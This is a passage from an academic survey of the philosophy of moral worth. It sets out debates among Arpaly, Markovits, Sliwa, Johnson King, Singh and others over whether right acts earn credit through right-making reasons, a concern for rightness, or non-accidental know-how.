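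A Kantian might resist by appealing to a different formulation, which tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. If an act is right *because* its maxim could be such a law, then the right-making feature is something close to lawfulness. Markovits's thesis would then require a motive much like Kant's respect for law, and Huck would fail the test. So the thesis doesn't by itself refute the Kantian account of duty. How much a Kantian has to give up depends on which formulation explains why acts are right.

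Markovits also disagrees with people who judge an act by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save a drowning stranger. If his dog had been there, he would have refused to leave it or been too distracted to notice the stranger. Markovits holds that the rescue is still morally worthy, as long as he acted for the right reasons. Herman made a similar point about temptations that never arise.

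This raises some difficulty for Arpaly, who asks what it would take to stop someone, but she uses the answer only as evidence of how much the person cares. The man probably cares about strangers a good deal if nothing short of his beloved dog would have kept him out of the water, and probably doesn't if a light drizzle would have. In *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains* (2012), Markovits says that her thesis describes one important sense of moral goodness but doesn't capture everything we admire in people.

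### Gert's objection about the strength of reasons

Markovits wants motives to match moral reasons in strength as well as in content. This would deny moral worth to the acts of people who respond to the right considerations but give them absurd weights. Joshua Gert objects that motives cannot match moral reasons in strength, because moral reasons have two kinds of strength and motives have only one.

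A reason has requiring strength to the extent that it makes it wrong not to act, and justifying strength to the extent that it makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. The two can differ greatly. The chance to save a stranger from a fire justifies seriously risking one's life, but most people think it doesn't require taking that risk. A motive, by contrast, is strong only in that it can prevail over other motives. Gert says that motives can no more coincide with moral reasons than a line can coincide with a square.

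Markovits could say that the motive has to match only the reason's requiring strength, but Gert thinks this makes things worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stranger's danger has a justifying strength of 9 but a requiring strength of only 2, which is enough to oblige a bystander to telephone for help. One bystander is moved by the danger with a strength of 2 and makes the call, so her motive matches exactly. Another is afraid of the fire with a strength of 7, so she will go into the building only if the danger moves her with a strength greater than 7. If she goes in, her motive is much stronger than the reason's requiring strength, so she deserves *less* credit than the woman who telephoned. The only way to restore the match is to raise the requiring strength above 7, but then running into the fire would be her duty, and there would be no supererogatory acts, which are good acts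 beyond what duty requires.

The objection defeats the requirement of an exact match in strength, but the right-reasons view can do without it. Arpaly doesn't require a match. She holds that deeper concern earns more praise, so the woman who goes into the fire deserves more praise than the one who telephones, as most people would expect.

However, there is a drawback to dropping any requirement that the strength of a motive be in proportion to the strength of the reason. Imagine a man who would walk ten miles through a blizzard to avoid returning a library book a day late, because he promised to return it on time. It would take a great deal to stop him, so on Arpaly's measure he seems to deserve far more praise than an ordinary borrower. Most of us would think he had lost his sense of what matters. Markovits's idea of proportion explains this reaction, and a better version of the view would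 probably require some proportion but not equality.

### Which right-making features count

The view also needs to specify which of an act's right-making features the agent has to respond to. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, is sympathetic to Arpaly and Markovits but argues that their accounts leave some realistic cases unclear. Moral theories count a range of features as right-making, and a person may have the right attitude to some and the wrong attitude to others.

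Suppose a woman returns an umbrella because it belongs to her neighbour, but doesn't care whether he gets wet. Returning it is right because it is his. If property matters only because people are better off when others respect it, then returning it is also right because of his welfare, which she doesn't care about. She deserves credit if worth depends on acting for the immediate reason, but perhaps none if it depends on acting for the deeper one.

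Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later revised the formula so that a person is praiseworthy to the extent that her act manifests an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, "correctly conceptualized", or for some part of it. As Toppinen describes the view, someone who leads danger away from a village is praiseworthy to the extent that she wants to save the villagers' lives for its own sake. Because a desire for part of the good is enough, the revised formula may allow some praise for the woman with the umbrella, if respect for property is part of the good and not just a means to it. Clancy thinks we need a procedure for deciding which features matter, and that once we have one, the view will be harsher than people expect. On his version, psychopaths are blameworthy, and many people who mean well are morally vicious.

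### The shopkeeper and the philanthropist

On the right-reasons view, as on Kant's, a shopkeeper's fair pricing has no moral worth if he does it only for profit, because profit isn't what makes honest dealing right. But on this view an act can have moral worth even if the person has no thoughts about duty. Kant doesn't discuss the shopkeeper who gives a child the right change simply because he would hate to take advantage of her, but on the right-reasons view his act has moral worth.

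Arpaly also explicitly allows for mixed motives, whereas Henson's models gave no credit to a shopkeeper whose conscience and greed were each too weak to make him honest without the other. She describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubted her abilities, and who enrols, gratefully and fearfully, when she learns that the course would meet a degree requirement. The student wouldn't have taken it otherwise, but it would be unfair to treat her like a classmate who had to be dragged there. Similarly, a shopkeeper who is honest partly because he doesn't want to cheat a child can earn some credit, though not much, since he would have stopped being honest if it had cost him his profit.

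The view departs furthest from Kant on the philanthropist. Kant says that he takes delight in spreading joy, which could describe two different men. One helps because he enjoys it, and would be just as happy with some other source of enjoyment. His own enjoyment isn't what makes helping right, so his act has no more moral worth than the shopkeeper's. The other helps because people need help, and is pleased when they get it. He acts for a reason that makes helping right, so his act has moral worth even though Kant would say he acts from inclination.

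Arpaly thinks that Kant overlooked the second man because he took inclination to be basically a desire for pleasure. She replies that it takes "quite a psychological hedonist" to believe that whenever an act brings pleasure, pleasure was its only motive. One can tell the two men apart by asking what each would do if he had to choose between helping and getting the pleasure. The first man would rather believe wrongly that he had helped someone than help and never learn the result.

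Arpaly agrees with Kant that the man who goes on helping others through his grief deserves more praise, but she thinks he still helps for the same reason as before, and his persistence shows how much he cares. The cold man has to force himself to help people even on his best days, which suggests that his concern is half-hearted. Arpaly thinks that in many versions of the story he deserves less praise than he would if he were warmer. She admits that Kant tells us too little about him. He may only seem cold, or he may be making a serious effort to become a better person, which would be praiseworthy in itself.

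Arpaly reaches her verdict on the grieving man by redescribing him. In Kant's version, other people's needs no longer move him, and he helps solely from duty. If Markovits's thesis applies strictly, and "the moral law requires it" is not among the reasons that justify helping, then this man's act, Kant's best example of moral worth, has none. That is at least as hard to accept as Kant's verdict on the kind man. A defender of the right-reasons view could say that the grieving man helps from duty only because he still believes that suffering matters, so his sense of duty reflects his concern for others even when his feelings fail. That seems true of many grieving people, but this man gets credit only if it is true of him.

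Toppinen thinks the conflict depends partly on the assumption that moral beliefs represent facts, as beliefs about colours and prices do. On this assumption, someone who helps because she believes it is right is acting for the reason that it is right, which is a different reason from the other person's need. If moral beliefs do something other than represent facts, being guided by one need not add a separate reason, and a person could act both from duty and for the features that make the act right. This would allow the grieving man's act to have moral worth, but only those who give up the common view that moral beliefs represent facts can accept this solution.

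## Sliwa and Johnson King: the agent must care about rightness itself

Arpaly used Ron and Huck to argue that a concern for rightness is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. Sliwa (2016) defends the concern for rightness by adding a knowledge requirement. Under her Rightness Condition, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by a concern to do what is right and by knowledge that the act is right.

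Each half of the condition excludes some people who meet the other half. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices for profit may know that he ought to charge them, but he lacks the concern. Suppose a woman badly wants to do the right thing about a friend's secret, can't decide whether to keep it, and tosses a coin. If the coin happens to land on the right choice, she has the concern but not the knowledge.

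Ron is a less obvious case because he has no doubts. His belief that it would be wrong to kill Tamara is true, but he infers it from a false principle, which would give the wrong answer about her Christian neighbour. So he doesn't know that killing Tamara would be wrong, just as someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it is correct doesn't know what time it is. Sliwa can therefore agree with Arpaly that Ron deserves no credit without giving up the motive of duty.

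This answer works only if people can know that particular acts are right or wrong without having a correct moral theory. Many decent people would give a bad explanation of why cruelty is wrong. If a bad explanation always ruled out moral knowledge, hardly anyone would satisfy Sliwa's condition. But most of these people would still think cruelty wrong if they stopped believing their explanation, whereas Ron would change his mind about Tamara as soon as he learned that she wasn't Jewish.

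Under this condition, some right acts done from kindness have no moral worth. Tal and Tierney imagine a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she cares about their well-being. She thinks she is doing wrong, perhaps because she is violating a university policy that she believes she must never break, but giving the extensions is in fact right. Sliwa has to say that the professor's act has no moral worth, while a colleague who gives the same extensions because he knows it is right gets full credit.

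### Johnson King's argument from accidents

Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, reaches a similar verdict by asking what it is to do something by accident. Her chapter "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" starts from a claim that both sides accept, that an act has no moral worth if the agent merely did the right thing by accident. In outline, she argues:

1. An act lacks moral worth if the agent did the right thing by accident.
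2. A person does something of a certain kind by accident if she has no idea that her act is of that kind.
3. Huck has no idea that helping Jim is right.
4. So Huck does the right thing by accident, and his act lacks moral worth.

Arpaly and Markovits accept the first premise. They also insist on the third, because Huck is a clear counterexample to Kant only if he has no inkling that he is acting rightly. So they have to reject the second. Markovits says it is "no coincidence" that a person moved by right-making features does right, since those features make the act right.

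Johnson King defends the second premise with examples. In one, a woman promises a friend that she will come to his gig at a coffee shop at six o'clock on Wednesday. By Wednesday she has forgotten, but she wants a coffee and chooses that shop because it gives 80 per cent of its profits to charity and she wants her spending to contribute to a fairer distribution of wealth. She walks in at six, sees her friend playing, and realises that she has kept her promise by accident. Her motive was good and going was her duty, but she deserves no credit for keeping her promise.

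Arpaly and Markovits can accept all of this, because the promise made the visit obligatory but played no part in the woman's motive. Johnson King points out that the woman was motivated to go to the coffee shop at six, and that going there at six constituted keeping the promise. But it is a stretch to say that she responded to what made the visit right.

Another of Johnson King's examples fits the dispute better. A dancer performs an improvised piece, and a communications expert in the audience sees that her movements spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. The dancer doesn't know the code or the poem. She intends to make the movements that make her dance a rendition of the *Elegy*, but she performs the *Elegy* by accident. Johnson King thinks Huck is in the same position, or a worse one, because he has considered whether his act is right and concluded that it isn't.

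Johnson King argues that right-making features depend on circumstances, just as the dancer's movements spell out a poem only because of the conventions of semaphore. One might object that Jim's being a person needs no convention to make it right to help him. Johnson King replies that if Jim were a serial killer on the run, his being a person wouldn't make it right to help him escape. A description of the act that ruled out every such complication would be far too elaborate to be what moved Huck.

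Another objection is that the second premise is too strong. A gardener who has never come across the concept of horticulture doesn't engage in horticulture by accident when he prunes a hedge. Johnson King replies that horticulture is the same thing as gardening, and the gardener knows that he is gardening, so he lacks only another way of thinking about it. Huck knows that he is protecting a person, but Johnson King takes protecting a person and acting rightly to be different properties, even when an act is right because it protects a person.

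This reply depends on a view of rightness that some philosophers reject. Suppose that being right just is producing the most happiness, as water is H2O. Then someone who knows that her act will produce the most happiness already knows that it has the property of being right, under another name. Johnson King acknowledges that it can be very hard to tell whether we have one property with two names or two properties that occur together.

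We may also doubt that the dancer example shows much about credit, because what she cares about has nothing to do with why anyone would want to hear Gray's *Elegy*. But Huck cares about Jim, and one of the main reasons we want people to act rightly is that people like Jim will then be treated decently. We could agree with Johnson King that in ordinary English Huck did the right thing "accidentally" and still doubt that this sort of accident deprives him of credit.

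She can answer with her positive account, on which an act has moral worth just in case the agent deliberately did the right thing. She thinks of this as an achievement, because the agent tried to act rightly and succeeded. A jogger who crosses the finishing line of a race he didn't know about hasn't achieved a victory, however well he ran. Whether this persuades someone depends on whether they already think of moral worth as success in trying to be moral. Someone who thinks of it as responding well to other people will not see what Huck failed to achieve.

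### What Huck does deserve

Sliwa thinks that much in Huck is admirable, but that helping Jim is not to his moral credit. Johnson King explains how someone can hold this view and still think well of Huck, though it can sound ungenerous to a boy who has just done something brave.

Johnson King separates being praiseworthy *for* acting rightly from being praiseworthy *while* acting rightly, just as someone can wear a hat while walking without the hat having anything to do with the walk. Huck's care for Jim is a good trait that he has even when he is asleep. She also thinks he is praiseworthy for protecting a person, since that is benevolent, and denies only that he is praiseworthy for doing what is right.

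The disagreement with Arpaly is then quite narrow. Both philosophers praise Huck for his concern and for protecting Jim, and protecting Jim is what made his act right. Johnson King can point to the woman in the coffee shop, who deserves some praise for supporting a charitable business but none for keeping her promise. Her friend could fairly complain if he found out she had forgotten him. It is harder to imagine Jim complaining that Huck protected him only because he was a person and never thought of it as a duty.

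Readers' admiration for Huck may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Johnson King thinks that on a natural reading of Twain's novel, Huck grasps at some level that helping Jim is right, though he could never say so. If that moves him, someone who thinks credit requires a concern for rightness can give him credit. Arpaly excludes this reading, so readers who admire Huck may not have her version of him in mind.

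Johnson King has since given what people care about a larger role in her theory. In an interview about her book *Praiseworthiness* (*Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Blog of the APA, 2025), she says that people are fundamentally praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. She now treats moral worth as a special case of the "extra credit" people earn when they deliberately act on good concerns.

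### Whether the agent has to know that she is acting rightly

Johnson King rejects Sliwa's knowledge requirement because people often do things deliberately without knowing that they are doing them. Her example is another Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* who helps a captured pilot escape and says he is doing it "because it's the right thing to do". They flee in a small fighter from a ship powerful enough to destroy it, so Finn's evidence doesn't justify the confidence he would need to know that he is saving the pilot. But if they get away, it would be churlish to deny that Finn saved the pilot deliberately.

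Johnson King treats moral uncertainty in the same way. Someone who does an act because she thinks it is probably right may deserve credit even if she isn't at all confident. This seems fairer than Sliwa's condition to a person who has thought hard about a difficult choice and can only make a good guess. An under-confident basketball player who is amazed when his shot goes in still scored deliberately, because he was trying to score. Johnson King contrasts him with her younger self, who failed school tests on purpose to avoid being bullied, sometimes by drawing penguins instead of answering. If the penguins had somehow been correct, she would have aced the test by accident. Huck is more like the girl drawing penguins, because his problem is that he thinks doing right would mean turning Jim in, not that he lacks confidence.

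However, Ron's case is harder to deal with without the knowledge requirement. He tries to do the right thing and succeeds, which seems to be the achievement Johnson King has in mind. She discusses a similar case, in which Finn frees the pilot only because he once heard that men in leather jackets should never be kept in captivity. She says it is natural to describe this Finn as having hit on the right act by accident. She thinks the case raises a general puzzle in the philosophy of action: how wrong can a person be about why her act counts as an act of a certain kind and still do that kind of thing deliberately? This is reasonable, but unlike Sliwa, she has no definite account of why Ron gets no credit.

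### Taking someone else's word for it

If knowledge is what Ron lacks, it should matter how people acquire moral knowledge, and they often do so by asking someone. Suppose a woman inherits a house under a will that leaves nothing to the half-brother who nursed their father for years. She isn't sure whether she owes him anything, so she asks a friend whose moral judgement has proved very reliable. The friend says she ought to give him a share, and she does so because she wants to do what is right.

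Sliwa thinks one advantage of her condition is that people can meet it while relying on moral testimony, which means taking another person's word on a moral question. If the woman can learn from her friend that she ought to share the inheritance, just as she could learn from a lawyer what the will says, then she has both the concern and the knowledge, and her act has moral worth even if she couldn't explain why sharing is right.

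Alison Hills disagrees. Johnson King reports that Hills grants such a person good motivations, but holds that a morally worthy act must be done for the reasons that make it right. Someone who only takes her friend's word that an act is right doesn't grasp those reasons. On this account, the woman deserves no credit for the gift until she understands why her half-brother's years of nursing count in favor of it.

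Whether she deserves full credit seems to depend on why she had to ask. She may have felt that both her half-brother's actions and her father's wishes mattered, but been unable to tell which mattered more. In that case, her friend supplied only the verdict. A wiser woman would have seen the answer for herself because she had better judgement, but it is hard to see why that should earn her more credit when both women had the same motives.

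But the woman may have seen no reason to give her half-brother anything. She may not care what becomes of him, and may want only to be told what is right so that she can do it. Her act still has moral worth by Sliwa's condition, because she has the same concern for doing what is right and the same knowledge of what that is.

The same problem arises in the case of Ron. Suppose he asks a rabbi he has good reason to trust, who tells him that killing Tamara would be wrong but doesn't say why. Ron now knows that it would be wrong, and he leaves her alone because he wants to do what is right. He still thinks that killing her would be fine if she weren't Jewish. Sliwa's reason for denying him credit no longer applies, but he seems hardly more admirable than before. She could reply that he deserves credit for trusting good advice when he longs to do the opposite. That is true, but most people would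 still want him to have some objection, for Tamara's own sake, to killing her.

### The charge of fetishism

Philosophers often state this worry using a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose Ann wants to meet the mayor. If she wants to meet whoever the mayor is, her desire is *de dicto*. If she wants to meet Tom, an old friend who happens to be the mayor, her desire is *de re*. Similarly, a person with a de dicto concern for rightness wants to do whatever is right, and thinks of it as right. A person with a de re concern cares about the things that in fact make acts right, such as honesty or other people's welfare, whether or not she thinks of them as making acts right. Ron's concern is de dicto and Huck's is de re.

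In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people care "non-derivatively", or for their own sake, about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He called caring only about doing what one believes to be right, in the de dicto sense, "a fetish or moral vice". A father who cares about nothing but rightness for its own sake might get up at night to look after his feverish son, but the fever would matter to him only because it is right to look after a sick child. Smith thought this was the same fault that Williams found in the husband who has one thought too many before he saves his wife.

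Many philosophers share Smith's reaction, and Markovits relies on it to argue, against Kant, that doing right because it is right is not enough for moral worth. Arpaly and Schroeder hold the milder view that a de dicto concern is neither a vice nor a virtue. Johnson King says this gives wanting to do the right thing the same moral standing as wanting some hummus.

Smith's complaint, in the words Tal and Tierney quote, is about people who care about "just one thing". Sliwa's condition doesn't require this. The father can love his son and also want to do right by him, as do most parents who think about their duties. But Sliwa says her condition is sufficient for moral worth, so a father who cared only about rightness would get credit too. She would have to treat him as a cold man whose act is still to his credit, the reverse of Huck.

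Johnson King draws a distinction that can make even this father look less odd, between wanting something as a means to a goal and wanting it because it is what the goal consists in. A woman who wants to eat healthily may want vegetables for dinner because eating them is eating healthily, not because they will bring about healthy eating later. In the same way, comforting his son is what acting rightly amounts to that night, so the father needn't treat his son's recovery as a means to some further thing called rightness. This removes the suggestion that he is using the boy, but we may still suspect that he would go back to bed if someone convinced him that he had no duty to get up.

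Johnson King also thinks that critics make an unfair comparison. They compare someone who has a de dicto concern and terrible moral beliefs, such as a defender of slavery, with someone like Huck, who cares about the right things and does right. The two differ in their beliefs and conduct as well as their motives. To find out which motive is better, we should hold beliefs and conduct constant. A person who cares about fairness may also be badly mistaken about what is fair, and then her concern will lead her to treat people unfairly.

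If an act is right because it is fair, it may be fair because it gives most to those who need it most, and that will have an explanation too. A concern for fairness is a de re concern for rightness, but it is also a de dicto concern for fairness. Johnson King concludes that de re and de dicto are two ways of describing motives rather than two kinds of motive. She finds it silly to suppose that the features that directly explain rightness have a special status that rightness lacks.

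This is a good reply to anyone who admires a passion for justice but despises a passion for doing right, since both are fairly abstract. It is less effective against critics who want the agent to care about people. In *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, Portmore argues that an agent should care about the rightness of her acts, and the features that make them right, only because she cares about things that matter in themselves, such as people. The sick boy might well agree, since he would be no happier to learn that his father got up out of a concern for fairness than out of a concern for doing right.

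Even if a de dicto concern is harmless, it might not respond to any real reason. Markovits argued that "I ought to" sums up the reasons for an act and isn't a further reason for it. Johnson King replies that both can be reasons, so long as we don't add them together. A statue and the lump of clay that makes it up each weigh 200 pounds, but together they still weigh 200 pounds. She thinks an act's rightness and its right-making features share their weight in the same way. So a person who tells the truth because it is right is responding to a real reason, though also thinking about why it is right wouldn't give her more reason to tell it.

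The best evidence that a de dicto concern does something useful comes from people who don't know what morality requires. Johnson King describes someone in a fraught situation who thinks that she really wants to do the right thing and only wishes she knew what it was. Suppose this woman has discovered that a close friend is cheating his elderly customers. She cares about both her friend and the customers, and each concern gives her a reason to take one side. Of her three motives, only the wish to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, explains why she lies awake trying to work out which side *ought* to prevail.

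Those who think this wish unnecessary could say that conflicting concerns are enough to make anyone deliberate. Someone who wants a holiday that is both quiet and cheap will deliberate if she can't have both. But she can decide by finding out which she wants more. If the woman found that she cared more about her friend than about his customers, she wouldn't think this settled whether to report him, and she might take it as a reason to distrust herself.

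This is a strong argument that a good person needs a de dicto concern for rightness, but it doesn't show that every creditable act must be motivated by that concern. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond has nothing to be unsure about, and can jump in for the child's sake without asking what morality requires.

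## What stops a right act from being an accident

Nearly everyone who writes about moral worth agrees that a right act has moral worth only if it isn't right by accident, but they disagree about what makes an act's rightness accidental. Arpaly thinks Ron does the right thing by accident when he leaves Tamara alone, and Johnson King thinks the same of Huck Finn when he protects Jim.

### Whether a creditable motive has to be reliable

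One answer is that an act is right by accident when the agent's motive could easily have led to a wrong act. Kant suggests this when he calls the link between non-moral motives and the moral law "contingent and precarious". On this reading, the shopkeeper would deserve credit if his motive led him to act rightly in a wide enough range of circumstances.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand arranges the economy so that the pursuit of profit always produces right acts. A shopkeeper there could follow his self-interest all his life and never wrong a customer, but Arpaly thinks he would deserve no more credit than Kant's shopkeeper does. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees that even extreme reliability would not be enough for moral worth, and finds Kant's wording misleading for this reason.

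Arpaly also considers someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. He has picked a great novel, but this doesn't show good taste, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes the novel great. He would still have no taste even if every scandalous book in his local library happened to be a masterpiece, so that he chose well every time.

The shopkeeper in Arpaly's world may still be lucky, because he might have lived in ours, where his motive could have led him to act wrongly. But nobody could pass a test that covered every possible world, since even sympathy and conscience would lead people to act wrongly in a strange enough one.

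These cases show that a reliable motive is not enough for credit. Markovits's example of a dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger, but would have abandoned him for his dog, is meant to show that a reliable motive isn't necessary either. But the example shows only that the man is unreliable. His concern for strangers may still lead him to do the right thing whenever he acts on it, because if his dog had needed him, he would have acted from love for the dog instead.

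Sliwa gives an example in which the motive itself seems unreliable. As Toppinen recounts it, Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be embarrassed if she is late for an important meeting, so Jean drives her to work. Sliwa thinks it is a fluke that Jean does the right thing, because the same desire to spare her friend embarrassment would lead her to do wrong in other cases, such as murdering the friend's ex-boyfriend because he embarrasses her.

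A natural reply is that Jean has other concerns that would stop her from murdering anyone. Sliwa answers that the dog-lover's case shows that moral worth depends on the agent's actual motive, not on what would have moved him in other situations. But then it is hard to see why a hypothetical murder should count against Jean. Toppinen offers a better answer. He suggests that the lift may be right because it helps the friend without seriously harming anyone else, and someone who responds to that fact is unlikely to kill the ex-boyfriend. He adds that Sliwa could probably find more plausible examples, since a feature that makes an act right in one situation may not do so in another.

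Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes a case in which even a kind and reliable motive leads to the right act by luck. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help him. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so he doesn't need help. Another housemate, Tom, knows this and thinks it would be funny to make Daisy's decision correct. He hides in John's room and shoots John with a pellet gun, so that John does need help.

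If Tom is always at home and always plays this joke, Daisy's kindness could hardly fail to lead her to the right act. But she still doesn't seem to be responding to John's need for help, since he needs help only because she had already decided to give it.

### Connecting the motive with what makes the act right

If reliability is the wrong test, a right act may be non-accidental only when the agent's motive is connected to the act's rightness. In her later paper, Arpaly says that both main views of moral worth try to describe this connection, one through the features that make the act right and the other through its rightness. The shopkeeper fails both tests whatever the market is like, because he is thinking about neither the rightness of his act nor the features that make it right.

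A right act can be an accident even when its motive is good. Singh adapts Johnson King's example of a woman who keeps a forgotten promise by going out for coffee. In his version, Dora goes to a concert because misleading evidence has convinced her that the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would go, and the promise is what makes it right to go. She may deserve some credit for her generosity, but none for doing the right thing.

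Dora's case doesn't help us choose between the two main views, since neither the promise nor the rightness of going moved her. Suppose instead that she goes because she thinks it would be right to support the charity. She wants to do the right thing, believes that going is right, and is correct, but it still seems to be luck that she acts rightly. Sliwa's knowledge requirement explains why. Dora's belief rests on a mistake about the proceeds, so she doesn't know that going is right.

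The case also depends on what determines whether an act is right. Objectivists think all the facts determine this, including those the agent doesn't know, while perspectivists think only the facts within her perspective do. Howard (2020), in *One Desire Too Many*, suggests that some worries about accidentally right acts presuppose one side of this debate. Dora's case may be an example. If her evidence determines what she ought to do, her evidence about the charity helps to make it right to go, and she goes for that reason, though she would still deserve no credit for keeping her promise.

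### Singh: acting on moral reasons as such

Singh argues that neither of the main views secures the right connection. Against the right-reasons view, he imagines Jack, a surgeon who is out hiking when a snake bites a stranger. Jack cuts the wound to drain the venom, and we are to suppose that this is the right thing to do. The cut is right partly because it will drain the venom, and Jack makes it for that reason, but only because draining venom fascinates him.

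Arpaly and Markovits can exclude Jack by counting only features that matter morally in themselves. Singh therefore changes the example so that Jack cuts the wound because this will save the stranger's life. But Jack is interested in saving lives only in the way he was interested in venom, and sees nothing morally important about it. Singh thinks Jack deserves no more credit than before, since nothing has changed from Jack's point of view.

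This second Jack is hard to judge because he seems to treat rescuing people as a hobby. Someone who jumps into a pond to save a child may also not be thinking about morality, but she cares about the child and isn't pursuing a hobby. A defender of the right-reasons view can give her credit and deny it to Jack.

Singh's case of Anna is more troubling for that view. Anna tells a friend a painful truth because it is the truth. She cares deeply about honesty and not at all about her friend's feelings, and on this occasion honesty happens to matter more. Singh thinks she does the right thing by accident, since she never considers whether anything might outweigh honesty.

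Arpaly discusses a similar case and reaches a milder verdict. She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him that somebody liked his work. The compliment is real, but she would have passed it on even if it had been false, and that would have been wrong. She thinks it would be harsh to treat her like the shopkeeper and give her no credit. Concern for someone's well-being is part of what morality is about, so it earns partial credit. Anna's honesty seems to earn partial credit too, although she lacks a concern that a fully creditable act would express.

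Singh argues against the rightness view with the example of Simon, who helps a friend move house because it is right. Simon thinks that acting rightly consists in helping one's friends and harming one's enemies. Much like Ron, he sincerely cares about acting rightly, but his principle gives the correct answer by luck.

Simply requiring both motives would not help. Toppinen shows this with Michonne, a sword fighter whose guru tells her that it would be right to lead a horde of zombies away from a village, but doesn't say why. Michonne wants to do what is right. She also wants to protect sentient beings, and she can see that leading the zombies away would do that, but she doesn't know that this is why it is right. As she runs off, the guru shouts the explanation after her. Toppinen thinks that her act gains no moral worth when she hears it, because her grasp of the reasons still doesn't guide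 her.

Singh therefore holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for sufficient moral reasons *as such*. Moral reasons are sufficient when they are strong enough to make the act right. The agent acts on them "as such" when she is moved by them because she takes them to make the act right. Suppose another woman tells her friend the same painful truth as Anna does, but only after asking herself whether it is worth the distress. Her reason for speaking is that her friend needs to know. Her concern for rightness explains why she weighs the distress and speaks only once she thinks the truth matters more, but it isn't a second reason for speaking.

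Singh's account is a good description of someone making a difficult decision, and it avoids the charge that a concern for rightness draws attention away from other people. It is less convincing as a requirement for every act that deserves credit. If Huck is as Arpaly describes him, he acts for a sufficient moral reason without treating it as a moral reason, so Singh has to deny him credit.

Singh accepts this, but thinks Arpaly's description makes Huck into "a kind of personhood fetishist", whose attraction to Jim's personhood has no explanation. He finds it more plausible that Huck tacitly sees Jim's personhood as a moral reason, although Huck would never describe it that way. Singh calls such judgements "cryptonormative", Alex Worsnip's term for judgements about what one ought to do that the person presents as something else. This may well be true of Twain's Huck, but fondness alone often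 explains why people are moved by a friend's trouble. Singh's reading also doesn't apply to a small child who comforts her crying brother but is too young to have even a tacit view about moral reasons.

### Toppinen: whether moral beliefs add a second motive

Toppinen connects Michonne's two motives differently. He thinks they are separate only if cognitivism, the view that moral beliefs represent facts, is true. He suggests that her belief that it is right to lead the zombies away might instead combine approval of whatever best protects sentient beings with the belief that leading the zombies away would do that. If so, when she acts on her moral belief, she would already be acting to protect sentient beings, and she would have only one motive.

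This explains why Ron deserves no credit. His belief that he must not kill Tamara would consist of his opposition to killing Jews and his belief that Tamara is Jewish, so when he acts on it, he spares her because of her ethnicity. It explains Huck's case less well, because Huck still believes he should turn Jim in.

Toppinen admits that he has no fully satisfying account of people who are unsure which features of an act matter. This is a serious gap, because these people seem most clearly to need a concern for rightness, as does the woman who lies awake over her friend's fraud. He also doubts that anyone has a very good theory of moral belief of the kind he needs. Singh avoids Toppinen's difficulty without giving up cognitivism, because it arises only if an act's rightness and its right-making features are both motivating reasons. On Singh's account, only the features are.

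### Cunningham: knowing how to respond to reasons

Cunningham agrees that an agent can be moved by the right feature and still understand it too badly to deserve credit. For example, Lucy promised her partner that she would take their children to school, but she has a minor work meeting that would be mildly awkward to miss. She keeps her promise without deliberating, simply because she made it. If she had deliberated, she would have concluded that even a trivial meeting normally outweighs a promise to one's family, but that she could skip this one because the drive would make her happy.

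Lucy acts on the feature that makes her act right, and there is nothing wrong with valuing promises for their own sake. But her decision reflects a badly mistaken view of how much promises matter, and Cunningham concludes that she does the right thing by accident.

Cunningham adds a condition to the right-reasons view. An agent deserves credit when the features that make her act right move her to do it, and when her response shows that she knows how to respond to reasons of that kind. She doesn't need to be an expert, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still fall off on rough ground. She also doesn't have to believe that her act is right. Cunningham compares her to a painter who makes beautiful portraits but thinks that only pictures of nature can be beautiful. The painter would deny that his portraits are beautiful, yet it is no accident that they are. His case is a counterexample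 to Johnson King's premise that people do something of a certain kind by accident if they have no idea that their act is of that kind.

Cunningham also argues that credit for right acts should resemble credit for other things people do as they ought. People deserve credit for forming sensible beliefs on good evidence, even though they usually don't stop to think that they ought to believe them. It would be odd if acts, unlike beliefs, earned credit only when the agent thought of them as right. Cunningham doesn't regard this argument as decisive, and a defender of the rightness view could reply that morality is special because trying to be moral is itself admirable.

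The know-how condition, surprisingly, leads Cunningham to deny credit to Huck as he is usually described. This Huck thinks that Miss Watson's ownership of Jim outweighs the fact that Jim is a person, which Cunningham takes to be as bad a misunderstanding as Lucy's. He gives credit instead to a more reflective Huck, who decides that Jim's personhood is a decisive reason to help him but mistakenly thinks that it isn't a *moral* reason.

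The comparison with Lucy is unfair to Huck as he is usually understood. Lucy's promise motivates her through her mistaken view, whereas Huck acts against his. He gives Jim's personhood too little weight when he thinks about it, but the right weight when the two men question him. If a person's actions can show know-how, Huck may have more of it than he can put into words.

Cunningham also needs to explain why Daisy gets no credit, since a disposition to help people in pain looks a lot like knowing how to respond to pain. He answers that a person exercises know-how only when she succeeds. A pianist who botches a fugue may know how to play it, but she isn't exercising that knowledge in this performance. When Daisy starts up the stairs, John doesn't yet need help, so she isn't exercising know-how. It is harder to explain why she isn't exercising it after the pellet hits him, when he does need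 help. Presumably it is because she is still responding to the first cry.

### Howard: matching motives to reasons

In *The Goals of Moral Worth*, Howard argues that an act has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons are sufficient moral reasons. The agent doesn't have to respond to those reasons in any special way. Howard calls this a matching explanation and defends it against an apparent counterexample.

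Two people give to charity because it will help the needy. One wants the needy to be better off. The other is an egoist who wants only the pleasant tingle she gets whenever someone in need receives help. Both act on the same fact, but only the first deserves credit. Philosophers usually conclude that credit depends on how the agent responds to the fact.

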